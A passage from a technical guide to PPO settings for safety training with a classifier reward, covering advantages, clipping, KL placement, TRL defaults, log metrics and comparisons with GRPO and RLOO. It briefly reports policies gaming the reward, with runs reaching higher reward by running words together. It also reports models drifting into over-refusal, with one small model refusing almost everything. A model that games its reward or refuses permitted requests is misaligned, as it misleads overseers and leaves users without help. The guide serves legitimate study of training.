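$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad V_{T+1} = 0$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and at the usual setting of 1 they count in full. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) then adds up these changes from each token to the end of the response, giving less weight to more distant ones:

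$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1} = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

This $\lambda$, usually 0.95, has nothing to do with the Lagrange multiplier in Safe RLHF. The example works out as follows:

| Token | $\ell_t$ | $V_t$ | $r_t$ | $\delta_t$ | Advantage $A_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 0.1 | 0.60 | −0.005 | 0.045 | 0.255 |
| poison | 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.221 |
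| control | 0.2 | 0.70 | −0.010 | 0.090 | 0.180 |
| (end) | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.895 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

The calculation starts at the last token and works backward. The last advantage is $0.895 - 0.80 = 0.095$, the third is $0.090 + 0.95 \times 0.095 = 0.180$, and so on. The first token has the largest advantage, even though the score arrived at the end. The value model's estimate was only 0.60 before the first token and had already risen to 0.80 by the last token, so the last token gets little of the credit.

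The score affects the first token's advantage in two ways, the more direct being through the sum. If the classifier had given 1.0 instead of 0.9, the last advantage would rise by 0.1 and the first by $0.95^3 \times 0.1 = 0.086$. This works for short responses, but the weight shrinks quickly with length. In a 53-token response, the first advantage changes by only 7% of a change in the final score, and in a 300-token response it hardly changes at all.

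Over longer distances, the value model has to provide the information. It learns from past scores that some openings lead to safe endings, so its predictions change early in the response. Huang and colleagues say the trained value model acts like a reward model for individual tokens. If its prediction falls from 0.8 to 0.3 as an answer starts to list the ingredients of a poison, the tokens at that point get a $\delta$ of about −0.5, regardless of how long the answer continues.

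A poor value model therefore does more damage when responses are long. Raising $\lambda$ makes PPO less dependent on the value model. At $\lambda = 0.99$, the first of 300 tokens still gets 5% of a change in the score. At $\lambda = 1$, every token gets the full change, but also all the noise from the later tokens. For "Call", $\lambda = 1$ would give an advantage of 0.28, and $\lambda = 0$ only 0.045.

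### The clipped objective

During the gradient steps, PPO measures how far it has moved each token with the probability ratio:

$$w_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid c_t)}$$

It then maximises the average, over all tokens in the batch, of

$$L_t(\theta) = \min\Big(w_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\Big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit, which is 0.8 or 1.2 when $\varepsilon = 0.2$. A clipped ratio is constant, so the token contributes no gradient when the minimum is the clipped term.

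| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Makes the token less likely |
| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Makes the token more likely |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

In the first and last rows, the token's probability has already changed by more than 20% in the desired direction, so PPO removes the gradient. In the middle two rows, the probability has moved in the wrong direction. This happens because all tokens share the same weights, so an update that helps one token can hurt another. PPO keeps the gradient in these two rows so that the policy can correct the mistake.

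At the first gradient step on a new batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect until PPO reuses the batch. The gradient at this first step is $A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, as in the basic policy-gradient identity but with the advantage in place of the reward.

Clipping removes a token's incentive to move further, but it isn't a hard boundary, because gradients from other tokens can still push that token's ratio past the limit. It also doesn't limit movement over a whole run, because each batch starts again from a ratio of 1. A token whose probability rose 20% in each of ten batches would end up about six times as likely. The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near its starting point.

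In the second row of the table, a token with a large ratio can dominate the update. For example, if the advantage is −1 and the ratio is 10, the unclipped term is −10. The documentation page *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* from verl, another open-source training library, describes an extra limit for this case, called dual-clip. At its default of 3, the term can't fall below three times the advantage, here −3, and a token whose term would fall below that contributes no gradient.

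### Training the value model

The value model learns to predict $\hat R_t = A_t + V_t$, the old prediction corrected by the advantage. In the example the targets are 0.855, 0.871, 0.880 and 0.895, so all four predictions should rise. The loss also contains a clip:

$$L^V_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\max\Big((V_\theta - \hat R_t)^2,\; \big(\text{clip}(V_\theta,\, V_t-\varepsilon_v,\, V_t+\varepsilon_v) - \hat R_t\big)^2\Big)$$

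Here $V_\theta$ is the new prediction and $\varepsilon_v$ is usually 0.2. For the first token, the gradient raises the prediction from 0.60 to 0.80 and then stops, although the target is 0.855. The next batch can raise the prediction further.

The right value clip range $\varepsilon_v$ depends on the scale of the reward, unlike the ratio's clip range. A step of 0.2 is large for a probability between 0 and 1. But with a penalty of −10 for unsafe answers, as in the Qwen Team's hybrid reward, a value model that starts at 0 would need about 50 batches to predict −10 for an answer that is certain to be unsafe. PPO runs with such penalties should use a larger $\varepsilon_v$ or scale down the whole reward, along with $\beta$.

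The value model also needs initial weights. Huang and colleagues copied them from the reward model, as did the Allen Institute for AI when it trained its open models with PPO (*Tulu 3*, 2024). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also lists the option of starting from the pre-PPO model with a new, randomly initialised output layer. The whole network can also start from random weights, but training then takes longer.

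The value model is usually initialized from the reward model, but this often isn't possible when the reward model is a safety classifier. The value model has to make a prediction before each of the policy's tokens, so it must use the same tokenizer as the policy, and a guard from another model family usually doesn't. The value model can instead start as a copy of the policy with a new output layer, but then its first predictions are meaningless, and so are the first advantages. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes a training library, therefore freezes the policy at the start of training while the value model learns, and gives the value model a higher learning rate. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) also trained the value model before starting PPO, even though that model was initialized from a reward model.

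That extra training makes sense even for a copied reward model. Huang and colleagues' reward models learned to score text only at the end token. At earlier tokens, their output was almost always negative, regardless of the text's quality.

### Where the KL penalty goes

Computing the exact KL divergence would mean summing over every possible response. Training code estimates it from the sampled tokens, usually with one of two formulas:

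$$k_1 = \ell_t \qquad\qquad k_3 = e^{-\ell_t} - 1 + \ell_t$$

Both are unbiased, meaning that their average is the true divergence. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 under the policy and 0.5 each under the reference model. The true divergence is 0.020. $k_1$ is 0.182 on the first token and −0.223 on the second, so its average is $0.6 \times 0.182 - 0.4 \times 0.223 = 0.020$. $k_3$ is 0.016 on the first and 0.027 on the second, which gives the same average. $k_3$ is never negative and varies much less, so it looks like the better choice.

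Training uses the gradient of the penalty, though, and an estimator with the right value can have the wrong gradient. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, analysed the gradient when the penalty is part of the reward, as in PPO, and when it is a separate term in the loss, as in GRPO. The gradients below are for the two-token example, with respect to the first token's raw output. A positive number means the penalty pushes the policy back towards the reference model.

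| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training in Shah and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Exact KL | 0.0973 | Not tested |
| $k_1$ in the reward | 0.0973 | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | Unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −0.0027 | Collapsed |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 0.1000 | Stable |

Only $k_1$ in the reward has the correct gradient. If $k_1$ is in the loss instead, its gradient is the gradient of the token's log probability. These gradients cancel on average because probabilities sum to 1. For example, if two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the average gradient with respect to the first token's logit is $0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0$. The penalty then adds noise and does not restrain the policy.

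Why $k_3$ fails in the reward is less obvious. Its gradient there equals the correct gradient minus the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. When the policy is close to the reference model, these two gradients nearly cancel, so almost none of the penalty remains. When $k_3$ is in the loss, its gradient is that of the opposite divergence, which still pulls the policy back toward the reference model. This explains why GRPO runs with $k_3$ work reasonably well.

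The tests used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on mathematics problems. With $\beta = 0.05$, putting $k_1$ in the reward rather than $k_3$ in the loss improved Qwen's scores, in relative terms, by 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions unlike its training data. For Llama, the larger gain was on mathematics. The tests used RLOO rather than PPO, and the reward came from checking answers rather than from a classifier. The gradient result is mathematical and doesn't depend on the task, but it assumes samples from the current policy. In PPO, it therefore holds exactly only for the first gradient step on each batch.

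TRL's PPO trainer puts the penalty in the reward and accepts either $k_1$, the default, or $k_3$. Hugging Face's documentation quotes a description of $k_3$ as "a strictly better estimator", but that description is about estimating the KL's value. Using $k_3$ in the reward collapsed for every $\beta$ Shah and colleagues tried, so $k_1$ is the better choice here.

The placement of the penalty also determines whether a token is penalized for later divergence as well as its own. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a correct penalty must count both, because an early token influences everything written after it. PPO does this automatically because it calculates advantages from the token rewards, which include the penalty. In the poison-control example, the first token's advantage includes a penalty of 0.005 for its own divergence and 0.013 for that of later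 tokens. A separate term in the loss would penalize the token only for its own divergence.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, found that the fuller penalty didn't help in their GRPO experiments on reasoning and search. They recommend a penalty in the loss instead, because reasoning traces are long and the rewards are reliable. A safety classifier's reward is much less reliable, so their advice is less applicable here, though a model that reasons at length before answering is closer to their setting.

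### Responses without an end token

The policy stops generating when it produces an end token or reaches the length limit. Huang and colleagues gave every response that reached the limit a score of −1, because their reward model had learned to score text only at the end token and its output for an unfinished response was meaningless. *Tulu 3* gave unfinished responses a score of −10.

A guard model can usually score an unfinished response, but one that breaks off after "First, you will need" may pass only because the harmful part hasn't come yet, which is a reason to penalise unfinished responses. TRL subtracts its penalty from the score, so the penalty must be larger than the score's range to ensure that no unfinished response scores higher than a finished one.

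Three of TRL's default settings need attention. The missing-end penalty is off. The length limit is 53 tokens, which suited the Reddit summaries but would cut off most chat answers. TRL also doesn't trim responses at the end token, so the classifier may score text the policy generates after it.

If a policy rarely stops on its own, its earlier fine-tuning may be the cause. Many scripts also use the end token as padding. Because training ignores padding, the model never learns to write an end token. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend a separate padding token.

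### Whitening advantages and rewards

Huang and colleagues whiten the advantages across each batch, so an advantage measures how a token compares with the rest of the batch. If the batch average were 0.2, the advantages of the last two tokens of "Call poison control" (0.180 and 0.095) would become negative, and PPO would make those tokens less likely even though the answer scored well. Whitening also keeps updates the same size when almost every response scores alike, so late in training PPO can make full-sized updates based on differences that are mostly classifier noise.

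Reward whitening is a separate option, which is off by default in TRL. It divides the token rewards by their standard deviation, then restores their original mean. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, whitening made summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred them less often. At equal length, summaries from models trained with and without whitening did about equally well.

The formula suggests why. Whitening the example's four rewards by themselves changes them from −0.005, 0, −0.010 and 0.895 to −0.36, −0.34, −0.37 and 1.95. Each token before the last then gets a reward of about −0.35, so a longer answer accumulates a larger penalty. A real batch pools many responses, but the effect is the same whenever the average reward is positive and the standard deviation is below 1. Refusals tend to be short, so this option could add to over-refusal in safety training.

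### TRL's defaults

These are the PPO settings in version 1.9 of TRL, from July 2026:

| Setting | Default | Name in TRL |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000003, falling linearly | `learning_rate` |
| Clip range $\varepsilon$ | 0.2 | `cliprange` |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.05 | `kl_coef` |
| KL estimator | $k_1$ | `kl_estimator` |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | `num_ppo_epochs` |
| Mini-batches per pass | 1 | `num_mini_batches` |
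| $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ | 1 and 0.95 | `gamma`, `lam` |
| Value clip range $\varepsilon_v$ | 0.2 | `cliprange_value` |
| Weight of the value loss | 0.1 | `vf_coef` |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | `temperature` |
| Maximum response length | 53 tokens | `response_length` |
| Stop token | None | `stop_token` |
| Missing-end penalty | None | `missing_eos_penalty` |
| Reward whitening | Off | `whiten_rewards` |

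Most of these numbers come from Huang and colleagues' summarisation experiment, so they are a sensible starting point but are not tuned for safety. Defaults also vary between versions and libraries, so it is safer to write every setting into the training script. In September 2025, Hugging Face still listed a default learning rate of 0.00005, about 17 times the present one, although its example commands already used the lower value. The default $\beta$ in verl is 0.001, a fiftieth of TRL's, which would make a policy far more sensitive to small differences in score.

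TRL's trainer takes a model as its scorer, so a guard classifier with its own template and tokenizer needs a wrapper that decodes the response, fills in the template and returns the score.

Before adding the classifier, a developer can test the installation on Hugging Face's benchmark, which uses the same summarisation task and a one-billion-parameter model. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the PPO model's summaries were preferred to human-written ones 64.7% of the time, up from 33.0% before PPO. A run that scores far below 64.7% has a problem unrelated to safety.

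### Reading the logs

TRL records these numbers during training:

| Metric | Meaning | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| `objective/scores` | Average classifier score | Flat from the start, or a sudden jump to the maximum |
| `objective/kl` | Average divergence from the reference model, summed over each response | A steep rise, or values that stay below zero |
| `objective/non_score_reward` | KL penalty, $\beta$ times the divergence | As large as the gain in score |
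| `objective/rlhf_reward` | Score less the KL penalty | A lasting fall |
| `objective/entropy` | How unpredictable the sampled responses are, summed over tokens | A sharp drop |
| `policy/entropy_avg` | Average uncertainty about the next token during the update | A sharp drop |
| `policy/approxkl_avg` | How far the policy moves within one update | Spikes |
| `policy/clipfrac_avg` | Share of tokens where the clip applies | A steady rise |
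| `val/ratio`, `val/ratio_var` | Mean and variance of the probability ratio | A mean far from 1, or a growing variance |
| `loss/policy_avg` | Policy loss | Large swings |
| `loss/value_avg` | Error of the value model | A rise that doesn't reverse |
| `val/clipfrac_avg` | Share of value predictions where the clip applies | Persistently high |
| `val/num_eos_tokens` | Number of end tokens | A fall, as more responses hit the length limit |

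The logs also include the learning rate, the number of responses so far and the number per second.

`objective/rlhf_reward`, which Hugging Face calls the ultimate objective, should keep rising, but a rising reward doesn't prove that the text is improving. Two of Huang and colleagues' runs with a billion-parameter model reached higher rewards than the others, but their divergence climbed to around 50 and 85. The policies had learned to run words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

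What counts as a high divergence depends on the score and on $\beta$. If the score is a probability and $\beta$ is 0.05, a divergence of 20 gives a penalty of 1, which equals the maximum score, so the policy does no better on the training objective than the untouched reference model. The true divergence can't be negative, but sampling noise can push an estimate below zero. If the estimate stays there, the trainer is usually computing its probabilities under different settings, such as a different temperature, from those used to generate the responses.

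Hugging Face gives 2, 1,000 and 0.1 as examples of `val/ratio` values that mean the updates are too drastic. The variance of the ratio and the clip fraction show large updates sooner than the mean does. The ratio should average 1 over samples from the old policy however far the new policy has moved, because gains in probability for some tokens offset losses for others. The policy loss is a poor measure of progress, since whitened advantages average zero and the loss starts near zero on every batch.

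In safety training, a drop in `objective/entropy` together with a rising score often means that the policy has converged on one short refusal. Shorter but useful answers could also cause both changes. TRL prints sample responses ten times during a run by default, but printing more and including some harmless prompts would help distinguish the two cases.

Running PPO with a single pass and a single mini-batch is a quick test for several bugs. PPO then takes one step per batch, so every ratio should be 1 and the clip fraction 0, apart from rounding. If they aren't, a common cause is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the same token's probability differs from one calculation to the next. Huang and colleagues turn dropout off. On the first batch the policy and the reference model are identical, so `objective/kl` should also start at zero.

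## Clip range, batch reuse and the choice of algorithm

PPO's clip limits how far a token's probability moves while a batch of responses is reused. In many runs the clip rarely takes effect, so the learning rate, the number of passes over each batch and the method of computing advantages are usually worth examining before the clip range.

### When the clip acts

Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step of a batch, when every probability ratio is 1. TRL's default settings take four steps per batch, so clipping can affect only the last three. With one pass and one mini-batch, there is only one step, so clipping never has an effect. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) notes that the clipped and unclipped objectives are equivalent in that case.

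Splitting a batch into mini-batches also allows the clip to take effect, because the policy changes between mini-batches. If PPO samples 512 responses and splits them into four mini-batches, it has already updated the policy three times when it reaches the last 128 responses. Çağatan and colleagues varied the number of mini-batches and the number of passes over each batch while training models on mathematics with GRPO, which uses PPO's clip. Training became unstable at about eight passes and collapsed by 16 in most configurations. With a single pass, eight mini-batches did not cause a collapse, but with four passes, extra mini-batches could destabilise an otherwise stable run. In the versions they used, TRL's GRPO trainer could repeat a batch but not split it, while verl could do both, so the same recipe could produce clipping in verl and none in TRL.

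Reusing a batch matters only if the updates are large enough to move the probability ratios. In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on a small simulated task of eight steps and found that the clip was inactive with 16 updates per batch but active with 64. In a language-model run, the logged clip fraction shows whether the clip is active.

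The clip can also act when the sampling and training software compute different probabilities for the same token. Many projects generate responses with a fast inference engine and compute gradients with separate training code. Even with the same weights, the two programs give slightly different results, so ratios differ from 1 on the first step. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the ratios of rare tokens vary most.

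They tested the consequences by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable algorithm should approach a perfect score. Without any limit on the updates, the mismatch grew until training collapsed, despite a very small learning rate. Training also collapsed when the limit used old probabilities recomputed by the training code, a common practice. The ratio's denominator should therefore be the probability that the inference engine recorded while sampling. Skipping the recomputation also cuts training compute by about 25%.

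### Why PPO needs both the clip and the KL penalty

The clip resets with each batch, so only the KL penalty opposes the policy's drift from the original model over a whole run. PPO computes this penalty before the first step on a batch, so it can't restrain the steps within that batch. If the policy changes sharply on the third pass, the penalty reflects the change only in the next batch. GRPO recomputes its penalty at each step, but the penalty still pulls the policy towards the original model, not towards the policy that generated the batch.

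A model trained against a learned reward can lose general ability even when its updates are clipped. Çağatan and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against such a reward with a clipped version of RLOO, and its average on six tests of general ability fell from 60.3 to 50.5. With a KL penalty, the average still fell to 53.1.

A larger KL penalty isn't always better. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game and found that accuracy with GRPO was highest at $\beta$ values of 0.0075 and 0.01 and much lower at 0.04. These values do not carry over to PPO with a classifier, where the right $\beta$ depends on the form of the score.

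A narrower clip isn't always more cautious either. Su and colleagues derive an upper bound on PPO's error with a term proportional to $\kappa(1+1/\varepsilon)^2$, where $\kappa$ is the divergence allowed within a batch. If $\kappa$ stays the same, reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises this term from $36\kappa$ to $121\kappa$. A narrow clip can discard the gradients of more tokens, so the remaining update represents the batch less faithfully. A large language model is unlikely to meet the bound's assumptions, and the true error need not follow the bound. Still, when updates are too large, it makes more sense to stop the passes once the divergence from the sampling policy exceeds a limit than to shrink $\varepsilon$.

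### Rare and common tokens

Several papers from 2026 argue that the probability ratio is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. A standard measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in probability over the whole vocabulary:

$$D_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi_\theta(a) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\big| = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,|w(a)-1|\,\big]$$

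Here $w(a)$ is the probability ratio of token $a$. In the second form, the distance is an average over all tokens the old policy might have sampled, but PPO's clip checks $|w-1|$ only for the one token that was sampled. Qi and colleagues call this a noisy one-sample estimate.

The estimate also treats rare and common tokens unequally. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002, its ratio is 2, which is above the upper limit of 1.2, so PPO removes its gradient. If another token's probability rises from 0.80 to 0.95, its ratio is 1.19 and PPO keeps its gradient, although the increase in probability is 150 times as large. A token that starts above 0.833 cannot reach the limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1.

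Policies sample rare tokens often enough for this to matter. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that 7.8% of the tokens sampled from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model had a probability of 0.01 or less. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in the first 50 steps of GRPO, up to 60% of the clipped tokens had a probability below 0.2 and had reached the upper limit. The policy's entropy collapsed over the same period.

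In safety training, this asymmetry could favour refusals. Suppose the starting policy opens with a refusal 80% of the time and with a safe partial answer 0.1% of the time, and both score well. In one batch, the probability of the refusal's first token can rise to 96% before the clip removes its gradient, while that of the partial answer's first token can rise only to 0.12%. This slows learning but doesn't prevent it, since at 20% growth per batch the partial answer would go from 0.1% to 50% in about 35 batches, a small part of a run with 1,950. None of these papers measured the effect on refusals.

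### Replacements for the clip

Qi and colleagues' method, DPPO, limits the change in probability itself. It removes a token's gradient when the policy has moved more than $\delta$ in the direction the advantage favours. Measuring that movement over the whole vocabulary would take too much memory, so the simplest version uses only the change in the sampled token's probability, $|\pi_\theta - \pi_{\text{old}}|$. A version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

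BandPO keeps the clip but calculates each token's limits from its old probability. With total variation as the distance, the limits are $1 \pm \delta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, which gives the same boundary as DPPO's simplest version. Li and colleagues mainly used KL divergence, which requires a numerical solver and adds computing time, though a precomputed table could avoid most of that extra time.

CFPO, from Çağatan and colleagues, replaces the clip with a quadratic penalty:

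$$w_t A_t - \frac{|A_t|}{2\varepsilon}(w_t - 1)^2$$

For a positive advantage, this expression peaks at a ratio of $1+\varepsilon$. Beyond that point its gradient pulls the token back, whereas PPO's gradient would be zero. Yao and colleagues' method, DRPO, multiplies the penalty by the token's old probability, so that it depends on absolute movement:

$$w_t A_t - \frac{|A_t|}{2\delta}\,\pi_{\text{old}}\,(w_t - 1)^2$$

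The table compares the methods for two tokens with positive advantages, using $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.1$. Each number multiplies the token's ordinary gradient, so 1 leaves it unchanged, 0 removes it and a negative number reverses it.

| Method | Rare token, 0.001 to 0.002 | Common token, 0.80 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 1 |
| CFPO | −4 | 0.06 |
| DPPO | 1 | 0 |
| DRPO | 0.99 | −0.5 |

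CFPO removes the abrupt cut-off but restricts rare tokens even more than PPO does. The other two methods let the rare token's probability keep rising and stop or reverse the rise in the common token's probability.

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the answer. In five large setups, DPPO learned faster than a version of GRPO with a wider upper clip, and it stayed stable while the baselines were often unstable. In a separate comparison, a three-billion-parameter model averaged 17.6% on three mathematics contests with GRPO's normal clip. Widening the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 raised the average to 20.5%, and BandPO raised it to 22.0%, so much of the gain is available without a new algorithm.

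Two of the papers also used learned rewards, which are closer to a safety classifier. DPPO raised the reward faster and further than GRPO did on two chat models, but a faster optimiser can also start exploiting errors in the reward sooner. Çağatan and colleagues checked for side effects. With the KL penalty on, their Llama 3 model scored 57.7 on the general tests after CFPO and 53.1 after clipped RLOO. On a test of following exact instructions, its score fell from 59.6 before training to 55.6 after CFPO and 47.0 after RLOO. Responses also grew longer under RLOO but not under CFPO.

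Yao and colleagues judged CFPO's penalty less favourably because their low-precision runs with it often collapsed. But they report a threshold of 12.5 for both quadratic penalties. On the scale of the formulas above, CFPO's gradient would then reverse only when a token became 13.5 times as likely, and DRPO's would never reverse, since no probability can change by more than 1. Anyone copying that setting should first check what it means in the published code. Their runs with no limit at all sometimes did well, but accuracy dropped during training in three of six settings, in one case from 25% to 17%.

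None of these methods has a published test against a frozen safety classifier. If the clip fraction stays near zero, replacing the clip is unlikely to change much.

### PPO, GRPO and RLOO with a classifier reward

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO as differing from PPO only in how it constructs the advantage. For a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, GRPO and RLOO calculate it from the rewards $R$ as follows:

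$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)} \qquad\qquad A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j$$

Every token in a response receives the same advantage. The next table applies both formulas to groups of eight.

| Rewards in the group | GRPO: higher, lower | RLOO: higher, lower |
|---|---|---|
| Four 1s, four 0s | 1.00, −1.00 | 0.57, −0.57 |
| Seven 1s, one 0 | 0.38, −2.65 | 0.14, −1.00 |
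| Seven 0.99s, one 0.97 | 0.38, −2.65 | 0.003, −0.02 |
| Eight 1s | 0 | 0 |

When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a gap of 0.02 in the classifier's probability can have the same effect as the difference between a pass and a failure. A gap that small is well within the calibration error of most guard models. A developer who uses GRPO with a probability score should therefore drop the division, as the versions of GRPO in Qi and colleagues' and Yao and colleagues' papers do, or use the classifier's pass-or-fail verdict instead. With RLOO, a small gap stays small unless the library whitens the advantages afterwards.

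The case in the last row becomes a problem when the classifier returns a pass/fail verdict. If 99% of responses pass and failures are independent, the chance that all eight responses in a group pass is $0.99^8$, or about 92%. Those groups give GRPO and RLOO no training signal about safety. In a batch of 64 prompts with eight responses each, only about five groups would contain a failure. Groups of 16 are almost twice as likely to contain one, but the same total number of responses makes half as many groups, so the number of useful groups hardly changes.

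DAPO, a variant of GRPO, deals with this by discarding uniform groups and sampling more. In Lian's experiments, this added more than 25% to the time per step and didn't improve accuracy. Selecting prompts that still produce some failures before training, as the Qwen Team did, avoids adding that extra time to each step.

PPO can learn from a single response. If the value model predicts 0.7 for a risky prompt and the response passes, the response did 0.3 better than expected, even if every other response to that prompt would also have passed. If the value model already predicts 0.99, a pass is only 0.01 better than expected, so PPO still learns little from passes when failures are rare. PPO also has to train the value model, which is often about as large as the policy, and errors in the value model's predictions make the advantages less accurate.

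Response length also affects the choice of algorithm. If one paragraph of a long response is dangerous, GRPO and RLOO penalise every token equally, while PPO with a good value model can concentrate the penalty where the danger begins. Standard GRPO also averages the loss within each response before averaging across responses. If a 20-token refusal and a 200-token answer have the same positive advantage, each token of the refusal gets ten times the weight. Lian saw GRPO drift towards short answers, some without any reasoning, when $\beta$ was small. With a safety classifier, the same bias could add to over-refusal. DAPO removes this bias by weighting all tokens equally.

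Direct comparisons of PPO and GRPO don't give a consistent winner. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) trained models to call software tools in several languages, using the same rewards and training budget for both algorithms. GRPO produced correct calls 66.9% of the time and PPO 58.4%. *AgentArk* (2026) used a learned reward model that scores steps of reasoning, and PPO did better in six of eight comparisons, always by less than one percentage point. *AgentArk* attributes this to PPO's value model making updates less noisy when the reward is imperfect. That would also favour PPO with a safety classifier, but such small differences are weak evidence for the explanation.

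### The Boundary Guidance experiment

The comparison closest to safety training comes from Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*. They study systems in which a classifier also filters the finished model's responses and replaces unsafe ones with a refusal. Training a model to pass such a filter, they argue, draws its responses towards the cut-off, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes. Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards responses for being far from the cut-off on either side. With $t$ for the probability of "unsafe" according to Llama Guard 2, the guard-only version of the reward is

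$$r = |t - 0.5|$$

A clearly safe response with $t = 0.02$ and a clearly unsafe one with $t = 0.98$ both earn 0.48. This reward makes sense only if the filter stays in place after training, because it also reinforces blatantly harmful text.

GPT-4.1 judged the whole system, rating helpfulness from 1 to 4 and harm from 0 to 3. Filtered responses automatically received the lowest score on both scales. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

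| Training | Helpfulness | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 0.19 |
| GRPO, guard-only reward | 2.75 | 0.03 |
| PPO, guard-only reward | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| GRPO, general reward model without the guard | 2.76 | 0.03 |

GRPO removed most of the remaining harm, while PPO made no statistically significant difference. The last row suggests that GRPO's success did not depend on this unusual reward. PPO hardly changed either score, so it seems more likely to have learned too little than to have learned the wrong thing.

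The settings make that plausible. Both algorithms made one pass through 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks, with responses of at most 96 tokens. Both used LoRA, which trains small added matrices, on a model compressed to four bits per weight. PPO used a learning rate of 0.00002, $\beta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a value-loss weight of 0.1. GRPO sampled eight responses per prompt, or about 63,000 in total. The published PPO settings don't include the number of responses per prompt. If PPO sampled one, it had an eighth as much data as GRPO and also had to train a value model from it. Huang and colleagues' PPO runs used a million responses.

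Each result comes from a single training run, and the paper reports no attempt to tune PPO. The experiment is good evidence that GRPO can work with settings under which PPO does not. It gives little evidence about how a tuned PPO run with the same number of responses would compare, or about rewards that simply favour safe text.

GRPO also failed in some runs of the same study. With the guard-only reward, a model with half a billion parameters refused almost everything, and its helpfulness fell from 2.13 to 1.40. When the small guard ShieldGemma-2B replaced Llama Guard 2, the helpfulness of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 2.99 to 2.10. Another version of the reward gave higher scores to responses to unsafe prompts when they were more clearly unsafe, so that the filter would catch them. The filter missed some, and harm rose from 0.19 to 0.29. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, guard-only GRPO still made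 Qwen2.5-7B less harmful, but it also lowered helpfulness by 0.24 points, a loss that did not appear with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

### Where to start and what to change first

For a new project with short responses and enough prompts that still elicit failures, RLOO or GRPO is the easier first choice because neither trains a value model. PPO's value model is worth training when sampling several responses per prompt takes too much compute, when the responses in most groups would get identical rewards, or when responses are long enough that it matters where the harm occurs.

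The table lists starting values for PPO in the order they should be adjusted. The values are based on TRL's defaults and the evidence above, and no study has tested them together on a safety classifier.

| Setting | Start with | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A mix in which some prompts still draw failures | Add harder prompts if nearly every response passes |
| Learning rate | 0.000003 | Lower it if divergence spikes; raise it if the score stays flat and the value model is learning |
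| KL coefficient $\beta$ | The value chosen from the reference model's scored responses | Raise it if the policy drifts or refuses too much; lower it if harm persists |
| Value model | Trained before the policy, with a higher learning rate; $\lambda = 0.95$ | Raise $\lambda$ towards 1 if responses are long or predictions stay poor |
| Passes and mini-batches | Four passes, one mini-batch | Cut to two passes or one if the clip fraction keeps rising |
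| Clip range $\varepsilon$ | 0.2 | Try an upper limit of 0.28 if rare tokens account for most of the clipping |
| Objective | PPO's clip | Try DPPO with $\delta = 0.15$ if clipping is still frequent |

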